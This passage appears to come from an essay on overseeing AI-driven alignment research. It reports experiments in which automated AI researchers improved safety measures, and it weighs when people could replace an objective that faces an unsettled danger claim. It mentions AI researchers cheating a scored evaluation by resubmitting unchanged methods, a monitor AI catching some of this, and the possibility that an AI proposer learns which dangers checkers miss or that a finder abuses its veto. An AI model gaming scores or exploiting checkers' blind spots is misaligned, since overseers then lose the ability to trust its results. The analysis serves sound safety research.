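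The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% on a test would have closed half the gap. Each problem had three to five such tests. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

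For all ten problems, the leading method improved results on another test that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly reduced misbehaviour in audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI holds conversations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Anthropic's summary reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat these figures as a direct comparison, because the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

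People had chosen the tests beforehand and a separate program compared the scores, so nobody had to decide whether a method's reasoning was sound. In Carlsmith's terms, this was "number go up" work. A second AI read each method's code for forbidden shortcuts, and a later review of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In most of those, the AI researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. We can't tell from the review how much cheating it missed, although Chen and colleagues say their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

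Similar projects from earlier in the year also used measurable results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could reduce specific safety failures in other models. Anthropic reported that its agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People again chose the measure, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that errors will become harder to notice once AI systems choose it.

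The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose problems that public tests could measure, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues when they caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Their experiment shows that AI can do useful alignment work when people have already turned the question into a test, but not that people can judge AI research when no such test exists.

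Someone also has to know which tests to write. In September 2026, after studying cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It then added a test that gives a model a hacking exercise it can't solve using only the permitted targets. A finder could suggest such tests before an incident, and people could run them to confirm its warning.

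### Asking for a different objective

People don't always need to settle a danger claim. In his exchange with Wentworth about halting programs, Christiano imagined asking someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, confirming its height requires very precise instruments, but anyone can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, people could reject an objective that has an unresolved danger claim against it and ask for one whose implications they can check.

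Engineers already avoid difficult checks in this way. Many websites don't let visitors post HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to confirm that a piece of HTML is harmless. They offer a simpler format that makes safety much easier to ensure.

Whether to replace an objective depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the danger claim is true, after any quick checks.
- B is how much more the original objective would achieve than the replacement if the claim is false.
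- L is the loss if the claim is true and a system pursues the objective.
- c is the cost of a full check.
- m is the chance that a full check wrongly clears a dangerous objective.

Assume that a full check never rejects a harmless objective, and that the two objectives are equally likely to have dangers nobody has reported. Compared with choosing the replacement, the expected gain from each alternative is:

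Going ahead at once: (1 − p)B − pL

Checking fully first: (1 − p)B − pmL − c

If both are negative, people should choose the replacement.

Suppose B is 1, a full check means a loss of 0.1, and the catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000,000. The claim has a 1% chance of being true, and a full check would miss the danger 1% of the time. The expected loss is about 10,000 from going ahead at once and about 99 from checking first. Almost all of the 99 comes from the chance that the check is wrong, so removing the 0.1 loss would hardly help. The check would be worthwhile only if its chance of missing the danger fell to about one in 11,000. If the worst outcome were a loss of only 100, the original check would be well worth doing.

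So the case for replacing an objective is strongest when the possible loss is enormous and an adequate substitute exists. The ocean task meets both conditions if alkaline minerals would restore the pH nearly as well as a catalyst. But the new objective also has to be easier to check, and it isn't automatically safer than the old one. An objective that allows only adding a fixed amount of a known mineral leaves far fewer plans to consider than one that allows anything that raises the pH.

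### If no useful objective passes

One objection is that people might reject every useful objective if they reject any with an unresolved claim. Suppose a finder makes 1,000 false claims about each harmless objective, and checkers leave one in 200 unresolved, at random. Only about 0.7% of harmless objectives would have no unresolved claims, so people would reject about 150 for each one they approved.

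The rule can contribute to this. With a possible loss of 1,000,000, going ahead makes sense only if the claim has less than about a one in a million chance of being true, and people can rarely justify such a low probability for a claim they can't settle. But the replacement will usually have some unresolved risk too. If both objectives have about the same chance of causing the same catastrophe, the risks cancel and people can choose the more useful one. It is therefore a mistake to compare an objective that has an unresolved claim against it with an imaginary risk-free alternative.

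Yudkowsky's version of the objection is about competition. He observes in the MIRI essay that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. If other developers would pursue a rejected objective anyway, rejecting it prevents less harm than the rule assumes. Christiano's view that useful work needn't be decisive partly answers this, since people could approve many limited objectives that help with safety. But if he is wrong and only a plan beyond human understanding would be enough, asking for a simpler objective won't produce that plan.

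Repeated rejection can also select for dangers that checkers don't recognise. Suppose half of all proposed objectives are dangerous, and checkers approve 0.7% of the harmless ones and 0.1% of the dangerous ones. About one in eight approved objectives would then be dangerous. If an AI proposes the objectives and learns from each rejection, that share could rise, because the AI may learn which dangers checkers overlook.

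Finally, the policy gives the finder a kind of veto. A finder that preferred one objective could block all the others by making claims about them that nobody could settle. People could limit this power by rejecting an objective only when the claim against it includes a specific plan and has passed the quick checks, and by having a different finder examine the replacement.
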